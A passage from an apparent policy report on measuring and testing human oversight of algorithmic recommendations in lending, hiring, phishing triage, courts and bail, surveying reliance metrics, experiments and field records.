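RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Someone who always switches scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores the reverse, so neither figure means much alone.

Suppose two teams of loan officers each review 200 closed files and disagree with the model on 60. The model is right in 40 of those and the officers in 20. Each team switches to the model's answer 45 times, a switch fraction of 75%. Team A switches in 30 of the 40 cases where the model is right and 15 of the 20 where it is wrong, for a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.25. Its members accept bad advice at the same rate as good advice. Team B switches in all 40 cases where the model is right and only 5 of the 20 where it is wrong, for a RAIR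 of 1.0 and an RSR of 0.75.

Reviewers can also rely on the AI too little. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. When the AI gave no explanation, their RAIR was about 0.30, meaning that when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only about 30% of the time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct. If a model is right in nine out of ten cases of a certain kind, and the file contains nothing that would identify the tenth, following the model is the sensible choice even when it leads to a mistake. They define the reliance level as

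*γ* = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ human's own answer)

and compare it with the level that a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose. A reviewer with a higher *γ* over-relies on the AI, and one with a lower *γ* under-relies.

They then divide the cost of imperfect decisions into two parts. Let *R* be the best score that a rational person could achieve with the file and both answers, *R*₀ the score from always following whichever of the human or the AI is better overall, and *B* the reviewers' actual score. Let *R*ₘ be the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the reviewers did. Then

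reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

If a perfect reader could settle all 60 disagreements correctly, *R* is 60. Always following the model would give 40 correct answers, so *R*₀ is 40. Both teams followed the model 45 times, which allows at most 55 correct answers, so both have a reliance loss of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Team B got all 55 right, so it has no discrimination loss. Team A got only 35 right, so its discrimination loss is 20 ÷ 20, or 1. Team A's main problem is that it can't tell good advice from bad, and telling it to trust the model less wouldn't address that.

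These measures need the reviewers' own answers from before they see the recommendation, which ordinary records don't contain. Answering first may also make people more careful and less willing to change their minds, so the test may not show how they decide when the recommendation is on the screen from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used a procedure with two or more steps. Twenty also used mostly novices or crowd workers, who may behave differently from professional loan officers.

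Raees and Papangelis also found no agreement on what to count. If a person and an AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, one common approach counts this as over-reliance, but Schemmer and colleagues' measures exclude it. Two studies could therefore report different over-reliance rates from identical behaviour. A regulator that asks for an "over-reliance rate" should specify the formula.

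A bigger problem for anyone applying the law is that these measures assess accuracy, not the reviewer's contribution. If a model is better than its reviewers in every kind of case, a rational person would always follow it. Reviewers who did so would show no loss on Guo and colleagues' measures, but they would contribute nothing to the decision. An organisation could therefore have excellent reliance scores and still make solely automated decisions.

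### Whether the recommendation improves decisions

A lender may also want to know whether the model helps its reviewers. This is hard to measure because refused applicants never get a chance to repay, so the lender can't tell which refusals were mistakes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues partly overcome it with a design in which the lender computes the recommendation, *A*, for every file but shows it to reviewers for only a random subset.

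Let *Z* = 1 if the reviewer sees the recommendation and 0 if not. *D*(*z*) is the decision the reviewer would make in each situation, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. *Y*(0) is what would happen if the lender approved the loan, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. If approving a defaulter costs 1 and refusing a good payer costs *ℓ*, the expected loss is

*R*(*z*) = Pr(*Y*(0) = 1 and *D*(*z*) = 0) + *ℓ* × Pr(*Y*(0) = 0 and *D*(*z*) = 1).

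Nobody can observe the last term. But the random draw gives both groups about the same share of good payers, so if one group approves more of them, it must refuse fewer by the same amount. The difference between the groups is therefore

*R*(1) − *R*(0) = change in the share of applicants who get a loan and default − *ℓ* × change in the share who get a loan and repay.

The lender can count defaults and repaid loans in each group. Suppose each group has 500 applicants. Without recommendations, reviewers approve 340, of whom 30 default and 310 repay. With recommendations, they approve 350, of whom 20 default and 330 repay. Defaults fall from 6% to 4% of applicants, and repaid loans rise from 62% to 66%. If approving someone who defaults costs the lender as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the recommendations prevent six equally costly mistakes per 100 applications.

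This method works only if showing the recommendation affects borrowers solely through the decision. A reviewer who tells an applicant "the computer thinks you'll default" could break that condition. Reviewers also shouldn't apply what they learn from cases with recommendations to cases without them, which is hard to prevent when the same person handles both. Because the AI didn't decide alone in any group, the method gives only upper and lower limits for how the AI alone would compare.

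Ben-Michael and colleagues contrast this with an earlier framework by Imai and co-authors, which sorts defendants by how they would behave under each decision. In "preventable" cases, the defendant would commit misconduct only if released; in "risky" cases, under either decision; and in "safe" cases, under neither. The measure is the average of *D*(1) − *D*(0) within each group, where *D* = 1 is now the stricter decision. A helpful recommendation should make judges stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones. This is closer to what people usually mean by a good decision, but it requires stronger assumptions because nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to.

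Neither framework settles who decided. Reviewers who blindly copied an excellent model would also make fewer mistakes than they would alone.

### Token overrides and familiar faces

When an organisation's legal position depends on a number, its managers have a reason to improve the number without improving the review. The override rate is the easiest measure to manipulate. A supervisor can ask reviewers to reverse the model's recommendation on a few tiny loans each week, or set a quota so high that they must overturn some correct recommendations. An inspector can detect this by having outsiders reassess a sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the model. If the overrides are right no more often than chance, they are poor evidence of review.

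Seeded tests stop working when people recognise them. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Officers at 40 airports performed worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff did. Officials suspected that local tests were not staying secret, and some airports struggled to find role players whom the officers didn't know. The gap later narrowed, and a 2019 follow-up, also titled *Aviation Security*, describes further steps to improve the tests. At the lender, someone from outside the review team should write and place the seeded cases, and change them often.

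Missing results are another weakness. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no TIP data in the 2013 fiscal year. Officials attributed gaps partly to having switched TIP off on new X-ray machines, and partly to older machines that couldn't upload results automatically. A lender could quietly switch off its own seeded cases during its busiest month, when review is probably at its worst, so an inspector should ask how many each reviewer received every week.

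Managers can lower the recommendation's measured causal influence by filling the test with files that have obvious answers, or by giving reviewers ten minutes per file when they normally get one. Whoever runs the test should draw the files at random from past cases and match the usual workload.

Shared errors are harder to detect because they don't require anyone to cheat. If the model and the reviewer both rely on another person's credit record, they will agree on the wrong answer. Underwriters who reassess the file will reach the same wrong answer if they see the same record. A seeded test can also miss the problem, because its author can plant only mistakes they have thought of. The best protection is to obtain some information independently, for example by phoning a sample of refused applicants and asking whether the record is theirs.

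### Which measure bears on which legal test

These measures cover only cases that reach a reviewer, and none of the laws sets a passing score for them. A court would have to weigh the results alongside contracts, logs and testimony. The appropriate measure depends on what the law requires.

| Legal test | Most relevant measure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines: no token review | Catch rate on seeded cases, and causal influence on clear files | A low catch rate or a high influence suggests that review is a formality |
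| UK draft criteria: a real review of each decision | Capacity check, then seeded cases | The check can disprove a claim that every file got a certain time, but an average can't prove any single review |
| Spain's AEPD: an independent conclusion | Causal influence, and RSR where reviewers answer first | Giving up correct answers to match the AI suggests dependence |
| California privacy regulations: the reviewer analyses the output and can change the decision | Seeded cases and the capacity check | Catching errors is evidence of analysis; authority needs separate proof |
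| SCHUFA: the lender "draws strongly" on the score | Share of low scores that end in refusal, supported by causal influence | Following 294 of 300 refusals looks like "almost all", even if reviewers read every file |
| SB 947: the employer "primarily relies" on the output | Causal influence of the output, compared with that of a manager's evaluation varied in the same way | A larger influence for the output supports a finding of primary reliance |
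| New York City's Local Law 144: the output outweighs every other criterion | The employer's scoring formula, or the same comparison if it has none | The formula may settle the rule on weighting without an experiment |
| Colorado's 2024 wording: the output can alter the outcome | Causal influence | Any reliable difference above zero is relevant |
| AI Act, Article 14: people can oversee the system effectively | Seeded cases in a trial before launch | Good results show that oversight is possible, not that it happens later |
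| AI Act, Article 14(5): two people separately confirm a biometric match | Share of seeded false matches that both accept | If each accepts 10% but both accept far more than 1%, they share errors or influence each other |
| Platform Work Directive: a human decides on suspensions | Seeded cases and causal influence on clear files | Confirming obviously mistaken suspensions suggests that software decides |

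## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations, and what helps them

Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran some of the first experiments on how well people supervise an algorithm's predictions. In 2019 they asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely it was that defendants released before trial would miss their court date or get arrested again. Only some workers saw a risk score. Those who did predicted worse than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The score also raised their estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. In a second study that year, which added loan applications, people didn't adjust how much they relied on the algorithm to how accurate it was.

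Other laboratory experiments have found smaller effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But that figure covers both good and bad advice, and people who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change their predictions. Experiments are more informative when the researchers know which recommendations are wrong or choose the recommendations themselves.

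### Attacks that the software had cleared

Many companies ask employees to report suspicious emails, and security analysts then separate the phishing attacks from the harmless messages. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that gives each email a verdict and a short reason. His 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company, and each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts, and a control group of 52 didn't. (The remaining 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts.)

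The agent had made no mistakes on the sample, so Bono invented some. Each queue contained one attack with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, both with plausible reasons. This is a seeded test, and it produced the following error rates:

| Agent's verdict | What the email really was | Analysts wrong without the agent | Analysts wrong with the agent |
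|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance, but the other two are statistically significant. At these rates, analysts would make about eight mistakes overall in a queue of 25 emails without the agent and four with it. However, the agent also made them nearly three times as likely to miss an attack that it had wrongly cleared. Some of that increase may come from the order of the emails, because analysts with the agent saw the flagged ones first, while the control group saw all of them in random order.

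Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, and Bono concludes that they did not accept its alarms without checking. They were less careful when it reported no threat. If recruiters behave the same way, they will be least careful with whichever recommendation lets them finish with an application, such as a rejection in the ICO's example of the manager who glances at the candidates marked red.

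Bono concludes that analysts should not review the cleared emails at all, because they mostly agree with the agent anyway, but the trial's figures make this less obvious than he suggests. Microsoft sells the agent, which already closes such emails by itself. Suppose the agent misses 20 of every 100 attacks, a rate Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. Analysts who see only the flagged emails would stop about 70 attacks. If they also reviewed the cleared ones, they should find another 11, more than half of the agent's misses. At the share of attacks in Microsoft's live mail, they would have to read about 70 cleared emails for each extra attack, and a company might reasonably decline to pay for that.

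### Debt cases in Los Angeles

A court can give a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that staff spend about four minutes on each request, although the average file is 55 pages long. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had fatal defects, meaning the court should not have granted judgment at all, and another 10% should have ended in a smaller award. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers checked, although six had fatal defects. No AI was involved in these reviews, so reviewers evidently approve flawed requests even without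 a machine's recommendation.

The team then built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements. It marks each requirement as satisfied or not, explains why, and links the explanation to quotes and tables in the original documents. The software discards any quote it can't find in the file. In a four-hour session, 66 law students received training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant.

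Averaged across the requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students alone, and they were 26% faster. The gain was largest for the date of the last payment, which determines whether the creditor sued too late. Students alone got this right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone. These differences were not statistically significant, but in the studies that Vaccaro and others reviewed, combinations usually did worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone.

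The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. For example, when checking the debtor's address, students found 13 of 19 defects without the assistant and 12 with it. Their overall performance on that requirement still improved, mostly because they made fewer wrongful rejections, which benefits the debt collector and not the debtor. When checking whether the creditor had asked for more money than its complaint allowed, students found 11 of 18 defects alone and 17 with the assistant.

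### Equal applicants and biased recommendations

Hiring experiments usually can't score reviewers against a correct answer, because nobody knows who would have done the job best. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, avoided this problem by making the qualified applicants equally good. The University of Washington team used data from 528 of the people it recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two qualified applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which a participant chose him.

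Participants first chose without recommendations and then saw three sets of simulated AI recommendations: one balanced, one moderately biased and one that recommended applicants of only one race. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI picked a white majority 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white applicants. The causal effect of the recommendation was therefore about 81 percentage points, compared with 71 for low-paid jobs.

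The moderate bias is closer to what employers might see, because the team copied it from real language models that had ranked similar CVs. In one version, the AI favoured white applicants for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, and participants chose mostly white applicants 75% of the time. Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them to a considerable extent. Hiring experience made no measurable difference, although most participants had little of it.

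Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article by the same researchers, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop don't deal with this problem. The result supports that argument on bias, but it doesn't show that people accept obviously bad advice. When four applicants are equally qualified, following the AI is as good a way to choose as any, so no individual choice was wrong, and the harm appeared only when the choices were added up. A participant who saw two white applicants recommended in one round had little way of knowing that the software preferred white applicants.

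### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got nearly the opposite result. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

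One group of participants chose between applicants without AI. A second group had an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. Most participants would have earned the most by always following the AI, whichever one they had. But even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They followed the fair AI no more than the biased one, and earned no more with AI than without it.

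Even this weak influence changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the biased AI it became a preference for men. The biased AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences still influenced their decisions in every group.

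The Commission's summaries of this experiment emphasise different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was fair. Both are accurate, but someone who read only the later one could easily think that overseers routinely accepted the AI's recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overseers' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice.

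Several differences between the two hiring experiments could explain the gap. The European participants were professionals, had money at stake, and had stated their preferences before seeing any applicants. They could also see real differences between applicants, which gave them reasons to disagree with the AI, while the Americans had to choose among equally matched applicants. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't conclude that professionals resist AI more than volunteers do, especially since Bono's analysts were also professionals.

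### Making the reviewer think first

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested three ways to keep people from automatically agreeing with an AI. Their 199 online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. With these designs, participants accepted wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they still accepted it sometimes. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work.

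Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation gives limited protection against wrong advice. In the cybersecurity tasks described in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), some people abandoned a correct answer after seeing a confident but wrong reply from a language model. Many other experiments also make people decide first, including the loan-approval task in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). In that task, every participant decided first so that the researchers could measure changes of mind. Without a group that saw the advice immediately, such an experiment can't show whether deciding first helps.

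The added time is easier to estimate, because someone who must finish a review before seeing the recommendation does all the work without it. In Los Angeles, the assistant cut review time by a quarter, and this requirement would cancel that saving.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a different approach, changing what the AI offers. People had to identify the legal provision that a piece of online content broke. One assistant gave conventional explanations, and the other was "evaluative", a design that typically sets out evidence for and against possible answers instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, people with the evaluative assistant chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than those with the conventional one. This fits Buçinca's finding that people do better when the software makes them think, although the designs differ too much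 to call it a replication.

In the same experiment, people had about ten times the odds of choosing correctly when the AI's answer was entirely out of scope as when it was a near miss. As models improve, a larger share of their errors will probably be near misses, so a reviewer who was good at catching an older system's mistakes may catch a smaller share of a newer one's.

### Explanations and citations

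An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Bono's analysts could read a sensible reason for each false verdict, which may be partly why they missed the attacks. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes and whether offenders would commit new crimes. Adding analyses written by a language model, in either of two formats, did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports that participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

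Results from the Los Angeles assistant suggest that explanations help more when they show reviewers where to check. An explanation such as "the last payment was in December 2022" could be wrong, but a link to the sentence on page 2 lets the student find out in seconds. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had linked free-form explanations to more over-reliance and verifiable explanations to less. Their own experiment didn't isolate the effect of the citations, because no group saw the recommendations without them, so the benefit may have come partly from having a good assistant.

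Like any extract made by software, citations can still omit relevant material, so a student who checks every link will miss a second contract that the assistant overlooked.

### Confidence figures

Another common proposal is to tell reviewers how likely the AI is to be right. Bono told his analysts that, on average, about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. This was accurate for the queue, where one such verdict in 20 was false, but it didn't help them identify the false one. The analysts may therefore have missed some attacks because they reasonably trusted the agent, not because they were lazy.

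A confidence score for each case would be more useful to reviewers if it fell when the AI was wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three chatbots 60 questions on Indian contract law and measured how often they made errors with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI, which rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. A reviewer who checked only the answers Meta AI expressed doubt about would have missed many errors.

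People also respond to how confident a model sounds. Participants in the *Bridging Expertise Gaps* study sometimes ignored correct answers because the model sounded hesitant. Software that expresses doubt could therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. For security alerts, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes displaying confidence in a way that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is, but its evidence comes from simulations. A trial with human analysts (25 students and 15 practitioners) is still only planned.

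### Training, pay and accountability

In the University of Washington experiment, half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone links racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first shifted choices about 13 percentage points away from racial stereotypes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could add such tests to hiring courses.

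That recommendation is premature. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern was also about which applicants people preferred for which jobs, and the analysis did not show that the test made anyone follow the AI less. The test takes about five minutes, so an employer would lose little by trying it, but it shouldn't count as proof that reviewers can resist a biased system.

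Worledge and colleagues gave both groups the same 80 minutes of training, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to the students' accuracy. People can know that mistakes have consequences without knowing how to find them. John and colleagues found that 81.6% of the Indian law students they surveyed knew that submitting invented cases could put them in contempt of court, but 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

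*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment with 180 people in which a new payment scheme significantly reduced over-reliance, but it also warns that a badly designed scheme can make decisions worse. Bono paid his analysts four times as much for recognising an attack as for recognising a harmless email, and they still missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had cleared. A lender that only adds a bonus for catching errors may therefore see little improvement.

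Accountability can also lead reviewers to disagree with an AI for the wrong reasons. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) argues that workers who always follow an AI may look lazy or unnecessary, and those who never do may look unable to adapt. A reviewer who worries about this might overrule some good recommendations just to be seen doing something. In Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted, so making such people answerable to their managers would not necessarily protect applicants.

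### A second reviewer or more time

None of these experiments tested whether a second reviewer catches what the first one missed, but Worledge and colleagues used a similar process to prepare their answer key. At least three research assistants reviewed each case independently, and the team used the majority answer. Two trained people with the same written instructions agreed on the date of the last payment only 88% of the time, so a second reader does sometimes notice different things. Each person spent about 14 minutes on a case, so three people spent more than 40 minutes in total.

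A second reviewer who sees the same misleading recommendation would add less. The agent's false reassurance caused many of the mistakes in Bono's trial, and it would reassure a second analyst too.

The evidence on time is also indirect. The law students had up to ten minutes per case, against about four for the court's staff. Even without AI, they rejected 73% of the cases with fatal defects, while the court had rejected none of the six in its random sample. The students also had a checklist and knew that researchers were watching, so time alone may not explain the difference. Giving every case an extra six minutes would take up to 3,000 staff hours a year, or roughly two full-time employees. That seems modest if the extra time works, and the court could test it by assigning extra time to a random half of its cases.

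### Green's argument against required oversight

In a 2022 paper, Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on research like his own, he argued that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore help agencies adopt algorithms that nobody should be using. An agency can answer complaints about errors or discrimination by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and she then takes the blame for a system she didn't choose and can't correct.

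He proposed institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain why one is appropriate for the decision at all and show evidence that any planned human review will work. The public or its representatives would examine this justification and could reject it. Walter (2023) similarly proposed that, under the EU's AI Act, organisations should test human oversight first and not rely on it where it fails.

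Others reply that reviewers who fail have usually been given an impossible job. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, but warn against arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any real ability to prevent it. They treat this as a design problem that organisations can address through staffing, software and how they divide the work.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes how people respond to a badly designed review task. In workshops, 12 computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades, and they wanted to know more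 about how the AI worked. The workshops didn't measure whether either approach caught more errors.

The Los Angeles experiment is the best evidence for the reply. Its assistant dealt with facts that the students could look up and had time to check, and they caught most of its mistakes. The phishing trial shows that access to the facts isn't enough. Bono's analysts had screenshots, links and attachments for every email, but a "harmless" verdict removed their main reason to look closely.

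Green has the better argument on statistical bias. Participants in the University of Washington experiment couldn't have seen that the software preferred one race, however the screen was designed, because four equally good CVs contain no sign of it. An institution has to count recommendations across hundreds of applicants and have the power to withdraw the system. Better reviewers can't replace this check, and the European experiment suggests that reviewers can partly undo it, since participants given a fair AI still acted on their own preferences.

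Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is harder to test because it concerns what agencies buy and how they defend it, and the participants in these experiments weren't buying software. His alternative could also be abused, since an agency might commission a flattering trial from the vendor. Refusing an algorithm doesn't guarantee a good decision either. If the Los Angeles court rejected the assistant because reviewers sometimes trust it too much, debtors would be left with the four-minute reviews that missed all six fatal defects in the sample.

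Green and Bono also disagree about what to do when reviewers fail to catch an algorithm's errors. Bono would let the algorithm handle those cases alone, while Green would first ask whether the agency should use the algorithm. Bono's approach is reasonable for most phishing emails, but for loan applications it would make every refusal a solely automated decision, so a European lender would first need a legal exception.

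### Limits of laboratory evidence

The participants in most of these experiments weren't doing their own jobs. The University of Washington team paid online participants $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and the Los Angeles students had never reviewed a debt case before. Experienced staff might catch more errors because they know the files, or fewer because they have seen the software be right many times. The participants' decisions also didn't affect any real applicant's job or debtor's wages, so they had less reason to be careful than real reviewers should have.

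The AI's errors were often more common in these experiments than they would be at work. One in 20 of the emails that Bono's agent appeared to clear was an attack. If attacks were as common as they are in Microsoft's live mail, the figure would be about one in 37, even with the agent missing a fifth of them. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so Bono's analysts probably caught a larger share of the attacks than they would in a normal week.

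Some of these distortions raise the catch rate and others lower it, so nobody can adjust a laboratory rate to predict the rate in a bank or a court. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because both groups had the same volunteers, stakes and error rate. But a design that clearly does better in a four-hour session might stop working after a month, once reviewers learn to type anything into the box that asks for their first answer.

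Laboratory experiments also lack the pressures of a workplace. A participant who overrules the AI doesn't have to explain the decision to a manager, deal with a growing queue or meet the rejected applicant.

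## Records of how people decide with deployed systems

Court and company records show how people decide when someone's job or liberty is at stake. As with the lender's ordinary records, though, a judge's agreement with a risk score may just reflect the facts the score is based on. To separate the score's effect from those facts, researchers look for situations where the recommendation changed but the cases stayed much the same. Many of the best examples come from bail decisions in the United States, because American judges have used risk scores for decades and courts record who missed a hearing or was arrested again after release.

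### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges could see whether each defendant was predicted to be low, moderate or high risk. A new policy then added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how risk was calculated. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the recommendation had not changed. Decisions without money bail rose by 50% for the low- and moderate-risk groups.

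Part of that increase occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After adjustment for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, such as convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Their low risk was obvious, so judges can't have learned much from the prediction.

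Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows an official recommendation shares the blame with whoever designed it if the defendant then commits a crime. The records fit this explanation but don't contain the judges' motives. If Albright is right, a recruiter who sees "score 42: reject" may decide differently from one who sees only "score 42", even though the prediction is the same. An employer might then reduce the software's influence just by removing the word "reject".

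The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial benefit in Kentucky had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the policy, found that it had increased releases only slightly, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime had risen too. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which presents research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, reports that many judges in Kentucky and Virginia ignored the recommendations. The Intercept also cites research from 2019 in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black.

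An auditor would have found a strong influence on judges in the policy's first year and a much weaker one five years later.

### Two trials that hid the score

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly withheld a tool's bail recommendation from the judge in some cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and these numbers effectively randomised which cases came with a PSA. Only the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

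The judge was usually more lenient when disagreeing with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Seeing the PSA brought the judge's decisions closer to it but didn't make them more accurate, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues. They counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime without it, and releasing someone who then missed court or committed a crime. If the PSA had decided alone, it would have made more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime, particularly by requiring unnecessary cash bail.

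These were interim results from 1,891 cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also notes that the first analysis of the trial covered only one judge. Another judge might have paid the PSA far more attention or ignored it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The Utah judges made their first decision from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer, and were much stricter than the tool's recommendations. In cases where the PSA recommended release without bail, they demanded cash bail about 80% of the time when they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% of the time when they could.

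The rearrest figures don't show whether the judges or the PSA assessed the defendants more accurately. Among defendants whose PSA was hidden from the judge, 9.8% were rearrested within two years when the judge and the PSA both favoured release, compared with 14% when the judge required cash bail but the PSA favoured release. The judges may have spotted a danger that the PSA missed, or some of the defendants given cash bail may have spent weeks in jail, lost their jobs and become more likely to reoffend.

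Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on value judgments, such as how bad it is to demand bail from someone harmless compared with releasing someone who commits a crime. Imai and colleagues therefore calculate the result for many such judgments instead of giving a single verdict. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked, because it made the judges more lenient. People who agree on the data could still disagree about whether the county should keep using the PSA.

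### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges improve on an algorithm when they overrule it. They used 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall. The recommendations still influenced them, as the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the point on the scale where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

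A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To measure only her skill at picking the right people, Angelova and colleagues compared her with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people she released − misconduct rate if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest risk scores.

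Misconduct means missing court or getting arrested again. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 (17.5%) commit misconduct. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores (15%) would have committed misconduct if released, her overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

This faces the selective labels problem, because she jailed some of those low scorers. But the city assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Angelova and colleagues used the results of lenient and strict judges to estimate what would have happened if the court had released the whole group. Without this near-random assignment, the same records would have been consistent with any share of judges from 0% to 98% doing worse than the algorithm.

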